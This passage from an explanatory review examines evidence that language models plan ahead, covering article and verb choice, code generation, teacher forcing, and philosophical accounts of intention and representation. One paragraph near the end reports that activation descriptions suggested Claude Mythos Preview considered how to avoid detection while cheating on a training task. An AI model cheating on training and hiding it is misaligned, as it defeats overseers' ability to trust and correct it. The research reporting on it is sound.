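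3. **Test the wording separately.** After removing the first line and the rhyme word, a separate language model would estimate how likely the new rhyme is after the patched line and after the original one. Using the same model to score every line would make the results comparable.
4. **Find out when preparation begins.** The researchers would repeat this after cutting the last two, four and six words, letting the scoring model finish the line each time.
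5. **Test for a chosen word.** They would patch between first lines that have the same rhyme but normally lead to different endings, such as "night" and "light". They would also check whether other words on the same theme become more common, since that would point to a change of subject.

If the patched rhyme appears but the wording favours it only in the last two or three words, the model stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it late. If the wording favours the new rhyme from the first few words, both the forward and backward conditions hold over most of the line. A switch from "night" to "light" without a change of theme would be the best evidence that the model had chosen a word. If patching the line break has no effect on a model that rhymes well, the model may keep its plan elsewhere, but a simpler explanation would be that it looks back at the first line.

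## Do language models plan ahead outside verse?

The best-documented example of planning in language models outside verse is choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow, which is a very short plan. The evidence for longer plans in prose and code is much weaker.

### Choosing a word to fit the next one

Hanna and Ameisen tested the five Qwen3 models from their rhyming study on three tasks of this kind. In each task, one form of the short word is more common, so they checked whether the models could produce the rarer form when the next word required it.

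| Task | Example prompt | Planned word | How often models chose the rarer form when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | accountant | 0.6B and 1.7B: never. 4B and 8B: sometimes. 14B: over 80% |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | 1 | 0.6B and 1.7B: almost never. 4B: just under half. 8B and 14B: always |
| el/la (Spanish for "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | pulpo (octopus) | Improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

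The small models made mistakes because they didn't use the result of the subtraction in time to choose the verb. They could do the subtraction, since they still wrote the right number when given the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

To find out how the models choose "an", the researchers looked for features active at "is" that represent the planned noun. They set these features to zero in prompts the model had got right, and multiplied them by five in prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing made "an" less likely, and multiplying made it much more likely. Multiplying random features didn't make "an" more likely. When the right answer was "a", neither intervention had much effect, probably because the model writes "a" by default and uses the noun only to override that default.

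The interventions also worked on the 4B and 8B models. When these models failed to write "an", they had far fewer noun features active than when they succeeded. They seem to have the connection from noun to article but often don't activate the noun strongly enough to use it.

There is a simpler explanation that the researchers had to rule out. Suppose the "accountant" feature adds a direction *v* to the activations, and the model scores "an" by comparing its final activations with another direction, *u*. Strengthening the feature by *α* then raises the score for "an" by roughly

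*α* (*v* · *u*).

If *v* happens to point partly towards *u*, the feature promotes "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only this direct route. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the noun features did harm as often as it helped. So the noun features must act largely through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

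The interventions also support Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample to the objection that "an accountant" is a single stored unit. In that counterexample, "there is 1", changing the features for "1" also changed the verb, though the direct route had somewhat more influence than in the a/an task. Hanna and Ameisen also found that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40% of the time. This helps to answer the objection, because a model that had stored only the whole phrase should have been unlikely to write "accountant" after "a".

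In the Spanish task, the interventions had little effect. The models had few features for the planned noun, and these responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender to determine the article. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's Spanish may be too weak.

The researchers had more success in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Horses, cows and birds take different measure words. When the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in 20 to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. The test used only ten sentences, but it suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to English.

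### Changing the answer to a question

*What's the plan?* also tests the choice between "a" and "an" in the same 23 models as its rhyming experiments. The researchers paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest each one. Using the same method as for rhymes, they steered the models from one noun to the other near the end of the question. If a steered model answers a question about elephants with "a whale" instead of "an elephant", both the noun and the article before it have changed.

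Steering shifted the choice of article in the expected direction in all 23 models. It was less successful at changing the noun, especially when the question strongly suggested a different one.

This is weaker evidence of planning than Hanna and Ameisen's result. Every pair contrasts a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering direction may directly make one article more likely. Steering from "elephant" to "owl" would be a good control, since it should change the noun and leave "an" unchanged.

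Differences in method may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about small models. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an", but they were tested on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. *What's the plan?* used easy questions about 20 common nouns and first showed the model one example of each article. It also measured whether steering changed how often each article appeared, and steering can do this even in a model that usually gets the article wrong.

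The same study tested Gemma 3 27B on questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by the start of an answer, "Now there". For this question, steering towards "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The change of verb alone therefore doesn't explain the change of number, which suggests steering changed the model's representation of the answer.

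The keys question was unusual, though. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. If the keys question was one of the ten test questions, it accounts for nearly all of that figure. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the answer from 1 to 3, so it may have affected the verb without affecting any plan for the number.

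### Short phrases in prose

Hanna and Ameisen had found that, in a few of Qwen3's couplets, features for a specific rhyme word were active shortly before the model wrote it. They used these features to test whether a model would prepare for the same words in ordinary prose. They gave the models fragments of simple children's stories and multiplied the features by three, five or seven. Strengthening the "night" feature changed one story's continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

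An output counted as a full success if it contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and the words before the target had changed to suit it. Larger models more often produced the target word and adapted the words before it, but even for Qwen3 14B, at most 10% of outputs met all three requirements.

The successes meet both the forward and backward conditions over a few words. But the researchers chose the target themselves, so the experiment shows what the models can do with a planned word but doesn't measure how often they plan one. The preparation is also modest, since "in the night" is a stock phrase, and Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features work by promoting short sequences that end in the target word.

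### Planning in code

Planning should be more useful in code, because an early choice can determine whether the whole program works. Nainani and colleagues applied their two tests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 60 short Python problems that the model could solve.

One problem asks for a function that sorts school subjects by their marks. Each entry is a pair, such as ('English', 88), and the model wrote:

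```python
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` means the second item in the pair, which is the mark. Nainani and colleagues examined the moment when the model had written `sorted(marks` and was about to write the comma:

1. A feature active at the word "sorted" already promoted the token "1" above all others.
2. When the researchers suppressed features promoting "1", the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma.
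3. The function then ended, and "1" never appeared. The new code sorted the subjects by name and failed the tests.

The feature passes both tests, and the researchers conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1". However, the prompt includes an instruction to sort by "the second value", and the model had repeated this in its description of the function. The feature may represent that instruction instead of the later token. If so, suppressing it would remove the comma because the model would no longer have the information about what to sort by. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases in which the later token is already in the prompt, but their rule doesn't cover prompts that contain the same idea in other words.

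Another of their examples has a more serious problem. The model had to "find the nth tetrahedral number", and it used a formula containing (*n* + 2). The researchers trace the plan for "2" back to a feature at the word "find". But a model like Gemma computes its activations at each word using only the text up to that word, so at "find" it had no information about which number to find. That feature can't be a plan for this formula, even though suppressing the group of features it belongs to changes the program.

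In the most convincing example, the model had to write a program that finds the largest number a list of digits can form. It began its solution with `digits.sort()`, and a feature promoting "sort" was active just before it wrote "digits". With that feature suppressed, the model instead began with `max_num = 0` and wrote a loop that finds the largest single digit. This opening makes sense for a different (and wrong) method, so the represented "sort" seems to have influenced how the program began.

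The procedure identified planning in 13 of the 60 problems and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In some of the inconclusive cases, the future token was already in the prompt. In others, suppression made the model's output degenerate into rows of quotation marks or repetitions of the word "the". The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, and the researchers found no rule that predicted when it would do either.

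They then tested the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. The planning problems may just be harder. On the tetrahedral problem, though, the base model had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula containing (*n* − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of target but does not create the ability to plan.

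### An early search for a longer plan

All of these studies look for a single later word or idea. In an earlier study, *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for several future steps at once. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks into a given goal arrangement, moving one block at a time. They then examined six-step problems that the models solved.

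A probe could predict the colour needed at the sixth step from Llama 2's activations at the first step 51% of the time, well above chance with six colours. But the prompt describes the goal arrangement, and the last step completes it, so the probe may have inferred the colour from the goal. The 51% is also probably an overestimate, because it is the best result from many probes, each tested on only about 80 problems.

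The team also ran a causal test, in which they hid the colours in all the earlier steps from the model's attention and then revealed one step at a time. Revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24 in Vicuna. Men and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't choose each move greedily, without regard to later ones. However, a greedy model would also need the earlier moves, because they determine where the blocks are now. The model's use of them therefore doesn't show that it had planned future moves.

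### Does training reward planning?

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text. During this training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that it can prevent a model from learning to plan, and they show this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model must write down the one that ends at the goal:

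```
          A1 -- A2 -- A3
         /
Start --+-- B1 -- B2 -- Goal
         \
          C1 -- C2 -- C3
```

Only the first step is difficult. To choose B1, the model has to work out which path reaches the goal. Once it has B1, it can just follow the line. If *G* is the graph and *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, … are the correct steps, the training loss is

*L* = −log *P*(*v*<sub>1</sub> | *G*) − Σ<sub>*i* ≥ 2</sub> log *P*(*v<sub>i</sub>* | *G*, *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

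Every term in the sum gives the model the correct previous step, so it can reduce all but the first term to almost nothing without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. The first term still requires planning, but it gives the model too little help to learn how. A model trained this way can follow any path but has to guess which one to take, so with three paths it would be right about a third of the time.

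As a check, they hid the correct earlier steps during training, so the model had to predict the whole path without them. Some models then learned the task, which suggests that the cheat had been the problem. But *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that this didn't work consistently.

The puzzle is an extreme case because all the difficulty is in one step and the later steps give no reason to work backwards. In ordinary text, by contrast, a model that predicts "accountant" early can use it to predict "an", so training rewards that short plan directly. Training gives the model less reason to prepare for a word far ahead if doing so doesn't improve the predictions in between. Hanna and Ameisen add that choosing the wrong article does little harm in training, because the text supplies the right one before the model has to predict the noun.

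When the model is used, however, it has to continue from its own mistakes. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), this mismatch between training and use can turn one wrong early choice into a series of errors. Hanna and Ameisen's verb experiment gives a small example. When they supplied "is" instead of the correct "are", Qwen3 14B and 32B often changed their answer to "1" to agree with the verb.

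Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, because a model can lose its reward after a poor opening. This is plausible, but the comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models don't test it well. In *What's the plan?*, instruction tuning made steering more effective on the neutral questions. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, it greatly improved the choice between "is" and "are" but made models slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an". They think the subject matter of the training explains this difference, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

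A better test would start from one base model and train two copies on the same problems, one by imitating correct answers and the other by reinforcement learning. Researchers could then compare how strongly later words influence earlier ones in each copy. Reinforcement learning might instead reduce internal planning in models that can write out their reasoning, because a model that writes down its plan has less need to keep one in its activations.

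### Evidence from newer models

Most of the studies above examined models that were small even when they came out. Llama 2 dates from 2023, Gemma 2 from 2024, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from the first half of 2025. Hanna and Ameisen could not study harder kinds of planning because Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters do poorly on the tasks that require them.

The most direct evidence from a frontier model of 2026 comes from verse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that describes activations in words, and found "rabbit" in its description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break of the carrot couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then turned both versions back into activations. Steering Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two changed the ending to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that activations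 at the line break can affect the ending in a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But some of the new lines were incoherent, and the edit changed the topic as well as the planned word.

The same paper describes a case outside verse. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five examples, descriptions of the activations mentioned the new language well before the model wrote anything in it. The descriptions also suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was not English. The researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

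The early mentions are useful for predicting a change of language, but they aren't enough to establish planning. The model could answer in Russian because of a belief about the user, without having represented a Russian answer as a goal. The forward condition requires that intervening on the early representation change the language of the answer.

Anthropic also reports a more worrying case, in which the descriptions indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. A represented intention to hide something could be a goal state in a much longer plan than one for a rhyme. But the descriptions sometimes invent details, and Anthropic recommends confirming them by other methods before trusting them fully. Showing that this was planning would require evidence that the representation influenced the model's later steps.

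The Jacobian lens, another recent tool, may help with part of that task. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a way to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how activations affect eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This is close to what the forward condition requires, although an average effect doesn't show what a representation does in one particular answer. The backward condition would need a separate test of the words in between.

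These methods also take a lot of labor or computation. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the traced computation for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work. The newer descriptions are easier to read, but each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so describing every step of a long transcript is impractical. As of December 2026, Opus 4.6 is no longer among the newest models, and the detailed tests of whether a planned word shapes the words before it were done on models that are older still and far less capable.

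## Is a represented goal enough for planning?

Hanna and Ameisen call it planning when Qwen3 14B writes "an" because "accountant" will follow, but Bush and colleagues' definition excludes this case. The two teams could agree about every activation in the model and still disagree, because they differ over what must accompany a represented goal.

On a thin view of planning, a system plans if it represents a future output and that representation produces both the output and the steps towards it. On a thick view, a planner must also consider alternatives, predict their consequences, evaluate them, and revise its plan when something goes wrong.

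### The case for the thin view

We usually attribute plans to people to explain why their earlier steps suit a later one. If a representation of "rabbit" leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "like a starving" and then "rabbit", the representation explains why the earlier words suit the last one. A researcher can also use it to predict or change the ending. If we learned that the model had considered and rejected "habit", we would know more about where the goal came from, but our explanation of the line would stay the same.

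Plenty of human planning seems to involve little comparison of alternatives too. Someone who knows only one way to the station and takes it has a plan, even though they haven't compared it with anything. *What's the plan?* points out that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their general planning abilities are limited. A speaker who says "an" because they are about to say "accountant" doesn't normally consider other nouns.

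Philosophers have had a similar argument about intention. Donald Davidson held that intending to do something means judging, without reservation, that doing it is desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between two options while knowing that neither is better. If Bratman is right, a definition of planning shouldn't require the planner to rate the chosen plan above the alternatives.

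The thin view also fits the safety concern behind much of this research. A model that represents a hidden aim and shapes its answers to serve that aim is a problem whether or not it considered any other aims.

### The case for the thick view

The thin view is too easy to satisfy. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened a "night" feature, for example, Qwen3 wrote "in the night", but perhaps only because that is a stock phrase.

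A "rabbit" feature could similarly make everything about animals more likely. The model would then write "starving" because it suits an animal, and "rabbit" because that is the animal that rhymes. The representation would have caused both the ending and the words leading up to it, but the model would not have selected "starving" to get to "rabbit".

Philosophers call a related problem causal deviance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes them so nervous that they shake. They shake because they intended to, but they don't shake intentionally. A definition of planning likewise has to specify *how* the represented goal produces the steps.

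A thick definition requires the system to select its steps because it predicts that they lead to the goal. This requirement matters more in Sokoban than in poetry. A Sokoban network that always followed the first route it found would often trap a box, so it needs to detect bad routes before it acts. A poet who starts a line badly can usually still find a way to finish it.

Requiring alternatives seems too strong for a general definition, since it would exclude the person walking to the station. Predicted consequences are harder to drop as a requirement, because even the backward condition depends on the model having some information about which words make which endings fit. If the model has no capacity to revise, it is hard to tell whether a represented future is a goal or only a forecast.

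### Forecast or target?

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe. In Anscombe's words, when the shopper gets it wrong, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". Philosophers say that the two lists differ in direction of fit.

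A probe that finds "rabbit" at the line break could be detecting a representation that guides the output, like a shopper's list, or one that only records what the output will be, like a detective's list of what the shopper buys. Steering helps to distinguish them because it edits the representation. Changing "butter" to "margarine" on the shopper's list puts margarine in the basket, but the same edit to the detective's list doesn't affect the basket. By this standard, the arrows in the Sokoban network and the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more than records of what the system will do.

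But a language model can have forecasts that affect its output without being targets. Suppose a model only predicts how a human poet would continue a poem. Let *x* be the text so far, *w* the next word and *t* a possible last word for the line. The model could calculate the probability of *w* as

*P*(*w* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(*t* | *x*) *P*(*w* | *x*, *t*).

A model might first estimate which endings a poet probably has in mind, then predict words that suit those endings. If a researcher raised the probability it assigns to "rabbit" as the ending, the model would be more likely to write "like" and to end the line with "rabbit". It would meet both the forward and the backward condition, although it only predicts the poet's plan.

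The philosopher David Velleman once proposed that human intentions are expectations that we make come true because we want them to. Bratman replied that if we had a general tendency to make our expectations come true, then expecting to trip over a step or mispronounce a word would motivate us to do it. It doesn't, so an intention must be more than an expectation. People can also intend things they don't expect to do, such as posting the bills on the way to work when they know they will probably forget.

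A represented future can also be a side effect. In the chess puzzle where White gives up a knight to deliver checkmate with a rook, Leela may well represent the loss of the knight, but losing the knight isn't the aim. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to separate aims from side effects. To a first approximation, an agent that does *a* intends the outcome *o* if some other action *a*′ would be just as good for it, provided that *o* was guaranteed to follow:

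*E*[*U* | *a*′, with *o* guaranteed] ≥ *E*[*U* | *a*],

where *E*[*U*] is the agent's expected utility. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

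*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies this idea to language models. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 advises calling an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice once the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the change is evidence that it intended the user to call one.

The test has limits when researchers can only observe behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version of their definition agrees with the version based on the agent's beliefs and utility, but only for agents that respond optimally to every such change. A network that had been aiming to push a box to a target would still fail the test if it kept pushing out of habit after the box got there.

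A supporter of the thin view could say that a language model writing its own poem has no other poet to predict, so a forecast that controls the output is as good as a target. This is reasonable as long as the words fit the represented ending, but the difference between a forecast and a target should show up when they no longer do.

### Disturbing the steps

According to Anscombe, someone can't do P in order that Q while accepting that Q won't happen if they do P. Once they accept this, they have to find another way to bring about Q or give up on it.

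Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, adds that intentions belong to partial plans that guide further reasoning. A person who intends to visit a friend on Thursday has a reason to work out how to get there. If the train is cancelled, they normally look for a bus rather than reconsider whether to go. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises this tradition with Cohen and Levesque's phrase "choice with commitment", and notes that agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed.

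These accounts suggest a test for neural networks, though this is an inference, since Anscombe and Bratman were writing about people. Researchers could change some of the intermediate steps, leave the goal within reach, and see whether the system finds a new way to the same goal. This differs from steering, which changes the system's representation of the goal.

**The couplet.** The experiment could work like this:

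1. Let the model read the carrot line, and check that its "rabbit" features are active at the line break.
2. Force its next line to begin "His hunger was a powerful", which suits "habit" much better than "rabbit".
3. Let the model finish the line.
4. Repeat the experiment with the "rabbit" features suppressed.

If the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful thing for a rabbit", it would have still ended on "rabbit" but with different words before it. If it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", it would have dropped "rabbit" but kept the rhyme.

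A pure forecaster should also end in "rabbit" occasionally, so the result needs a baseline. If *d* stands for the forced words, a forecaster should update its odds in line with Bayes' rule:

*P*(rabbit | *d*) / *P*(habit | *d*) = [*P*(rabbit) / *P*(habit)] × [*P*(*d* | rabbit) / *P*(*d* | habit)].

If the two endings start out equally likely, and lines that end in "habit" are nine times as likely as lines that end in "rabbit" to begin with the forced words, the forecaster should choose "rabbit" over "habit" only 10% of the time. A model with "rabbit" as its target should choose it more often, and suppressing the "rabbit" features should remove the difference.

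The carrot couplet may not be the best material for this test. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so a switch to "habit" might only mean that the model hadn't yet chosen between them. A better test would use a poem where one ending clearly dominates.

*Planning or Improvisation?* comes closest to a disturbance test on couplets. In it, Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B, which changed how the lines began. When Jacopin injected the "around" feature without suppressing anything, 164 of 720 lines still ended on the poem's own rhyme, compared with 220 without steering. The direction of the change varied between prompts.

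A model can recover its rhyme after a disturbance without having planned it. If it looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme, it will recover from almost any change to the middle of the second. Jacopin found no sign that Gemma 2 2B stores its rhyme at the line break. The test therefore has to show that the model returns to a particular word, and that the early representation of that word causes the return.

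**"A" and "an".** Hanna and Ameisen ran part of a disturbance test by supplying the wrong article. The best models sometimes still wrote the expected noun, which suggests that the noun is more than a passive forecast. But a model that compensated for the wrong article would write something like "a qualified accountant" rather than "a accountant", repairing the grammar and still reaching the noun. Counting such answers would be an easy and informative experiment.

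Their verb experiment suggests the opposite. Supplying the wrong verb often changed the number that followed, even though the answer to a subtraction shouldn't depend on the verb. In this case the models behaved like the detective, who corrects the list to match the basket.

Bush and colleagues changed walls while a network was partway through a Sokoban level, which is close to a disturbance test, though they didn't design it as one. The network found another route to the same target in all five examples with an added wall, but it took the new shortcut in only three of the five with a wall removed.

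Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. That would resemble Bratman's point that people don't keep reconsidering a settled plan. But a simpler explanation is that a new wall sends out signals that erase the old route, while a new gap doesn't.

Ten examples are too few to show how often the network adapts. There is also a problem with using new walls to test for commitment, because a network that worked out everything afresh from the altered board would find a new route as well. A better experiment would use levels in which a box could go to either of two equally good targets:

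1. Wait until the network's arrows lead to one of the targets.
2. Move the box to a square from which both targets are still equally good.
3. Record how often the network returns to its original choice.
4. Repeat this after erasing the stored route.

If the network favoured its original target only while the route was in memory, the stored route would be working as a commitment.

Leela's chess policy network carries no activations from one move to the next. If it still goes for checkmate after an unexpected reply, it must have found the attack again from the new position. Disrupting the game between moves therefore can't show whether the network was committed to a plan.

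### What the test can't show

Passing the disturbance test isn't enough for planning. A thermostat compensates when someone opens a window, but it doesn't work out a sequence of steps. Passing the test is evidence that a represented future is a target, but researchers would still need to show that this representation shapes the steps in advance.

A model could also pass by predicting what a determined poet would write. If a good poet would find a way back to "rabbit" after an awkward start, a model that predicted the poet well enough would find the same way back. Whether the model has a plan or only forecasts one would then make little difference to what it writes, but the distinction could still matter for predicting what the model would do when imitating someone less determined.

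*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar behavioural test, measuring how language models respond when a tower they are building falls down. Ranking the models by their willingness to rebuild it gave much the same order as the paper's other tasks. This is evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the models represents the finished tower.

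*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such test can be objective. A tennis player's shots could serve either the goal of winning or the goal of winning within a certain time. According to the paper, a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. The couplet raises the same difficulty, since the goal might be "rabbit", any word that rhymes with "grab it", or just a sensible line.

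This is a good reason to be careful when naming a goal, but interventions can still rule out some descriptions. If a model returns to "rabbit" when "habit" would be easier, a goal of finding any rhyme doesn't explain its behaviour. Researchers can only compare the descriptions they have thought of, but that is true of most scientific explanations.

### When does an activation represent anything?

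The argument so far assumes that "rabbit" features represent rabbits, or at least the word. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), argues that cognitive scientists often call something a representation when it only passes on a cause. The firing pin in a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet, but we gain nothing by calling the pin a representation of the trigger. For Ramsey, a state counts as a representation only if we have to treat it as standing for something to understand its job in the system.

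Activation patching alone doesn't meet this standard. As a control for their patching experiments, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Hardly any of the resulting couplets had the target rhyme. When they used activations from the matching line that ended in "fear", up to 96% of couplets had it in Gemma 3 27B and up to 90% in Qwen3 32B. The effect therefore depends on which rhyme the activations carry. But that would also be true if the activations were only passing on the sound of the first line, which they may be.

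Nicholas Shea offers a more positive account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing or mirrors its structure, and if this relationship helps explain how the system reliably achieves an outcome that learning or evolution has reinforced. The "accountant" features in Qwen3 fit this account well. They correlate with a noun that the model hasn't written yet, and the correlation helps explain how the model chooses the right article, which its training rewarded.

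The Sokoban arrows are an even stronger example, because they connect across the board in the same way as the pushes they stand for. Unlike a firing pin, which can break but can't be mistaken, they can also be wrong about what will happen. Philosophers usually expect this of a representation. When Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no player, it still drew routes from the boxes to the targets, although nobody was there to push the boxes. In some of these levels the routes later disappeared, and the researchers don't know why.

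These accounts also help us decide whether a model that counts in twos already represents 6 when it has just written 2. On Shea's account, it matters whether a connection with the 6 helps explain the model's success. If the model needs only the latest number to get the next one right, we have no reason to say it represents 6 in advance.

### Does constant time per token rule out planning?

A different argument holds that language models can't plan, whatever their activations represent. *What's the plan?* quotes Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who argue that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Hard planning problems take more work than easy ones, so a model that uses the same amount of computation on each token regardless of difficulty can't be doing all the work that the hard problems require.

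Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast on every board as boards get bigger. A network with a fixed amount of computation per move should not be able to guarantee the right move on boards of every size.

*What's the plan?* replies that models could still do a simpler, heuristic kind of planning, as people do. This seems right. The DRC network also has a fixed amount of computation for every move, yet its routes solve nearly all of its standard levels. If limited computation ruled out planning, it would rule out human planning too, because people have limited time to think.

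A model that spends constant time on each token can also spend more time on an answer by writing more tokens. A model with *L* layers can perform about *L* steps in sequence while computing one token. If it writes *N* tokens before answering, and each one feeds into the next, the longest possible sequence is about *N* × *L* steps. Models in use in December 2026 often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so we can infer little about what they can work out overall from the limit on a single token.

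The argument gives us a reason to expect limits on how far ahead a network can plan without writing anything down, and the evidence from games fits this. Leela's look-ahead seems to fade at around the seventh move, and the DRC network's routes fade on very large boards.

### How the four cases compare

The table scores the four best-studied cases against the conditions of both views. "Shown causally" means an intervention had the effect the condition requires. "Suggested" means the evidence comes from inspected examples, or from interventions whose results have another plausible explanation.

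| Condition | Chess (Leela) | Sokoban (DRC) | Couplet (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | "a" or "an" (Qwen3 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The representation causes the later output | Untested | Shown causally | Shown causally | Shown causally |
| It shapes the steps before that output | Shown causally, in selected puzzles | Shown causally | Shown causally, in a few lines | Shown causally |
| The system represents alternatives | Suggested | Shown causally, on constructed levels | Shown causally, but only for endings | Untested |
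| It predicts the consequences of its steps | Suggested | Shown causally, for walls | Untested | Untested |
| It chooses between options by their consequences | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested |
| It finds new steps to the same goal after a disturbance | Untested | Suggested | Untested | Untested |

The first entry for chess reflects a limit in the extensive evidence that Leela looks ahead. The experiments measured how a represented third move affects the *first* move. Nobody has shown that the early representation causes the network to play the third move when the time comes, and it probably doesn't, since the network starts again from the new position. Leela therefore meets the backward condition in these puzzles but not the forward one, so Hanna and Ameisen's definition would exclude Leela if applied to moves instead of words.

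For "a" and "an", the evidence for the forward condition comes partly from a separate steering experiment. Strengthening the features for a noun often made the models write that noun, but rarely made them write an article. The models could therefore reach the goal without taking the step that normally leads to it, so the top two rows need separate evidence.

On the thin view, Sokoban, the couplet and the choice of article all count as planning, although the evidence for the couplet rests on a few examples. On the thick view, only the Sokoban network comes close to planning, and researchers still have to show that it compares routes by their consequences.

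The "untested" entries for language models are not evidence that those models lack the abilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 14B are also far weaker than the best models of December 2026, which may well do things that neither of them can. A disturbance test would be a practical first test for newer models because forcing a few words into an answer is easy, and researchers need access to the activations only to check what caused the recovery.

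## Can a system plan without representing its goal?

An internal criterion can also wrongly exclude systems that plan. Possible counterexamples include systems that write their plans down, systems that follow habits learned from earlier planning, systems whose goals researchers have failed to find, and systems guided by their surroundings.

### Plans on paper

Suppose a language model reasons in writing before it answers the carrot line. It notes that its reply should end in "rabbit" and lead up to it with a comparison, then writes the couplet. These notes are clearly a plan. But while the model is writing "His hunger was", its activations at that position may not represent "rabbit" at all, because it can look the word up in its notes when it needs it. With a ten-step plan, one internal state is even less likely to represent every step.

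Hanna and Ameisen avoid the problem by limiting their definition to latent planning, in which a model doesn't write out its plan. Another option is to count the written plan as part of the system and require that it influence the steps. Researchers can test this by editing the plan. If they change "rabbit" to "habit" and the model writes "a powerful habit", the plan guided the line. If the model still writes about a starving rabbit, it probably wasn't relying on the plan.

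Feature-based tests work poorly for written plans. Nainani and colleagues don't count features for words already in the prompt, and the same caution would apply to words in the model's own notes. A model that wrote down all its plans would be hard to classify with such tests, even though its planning would be unusually easy to see.

A written plan also needs interpretation by whoever uses it. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, compare using a plan to following directions. Their example is a three-block walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions included crossing Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner. They left out a fence that people had to walk around and a parking lot that someone could mistake for a turning. Three people who didn't know the area still found the station. A model also has to interpret each step of its written plan, so someone reading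 the plan can't predict the model's actions as they could by reading a computer program.

Because a system can write its plan down, the criterion can't require its activations to hold the whole plan at once. It can still require that something represents the plan and that the system uses it.

### Habits learned from a planner

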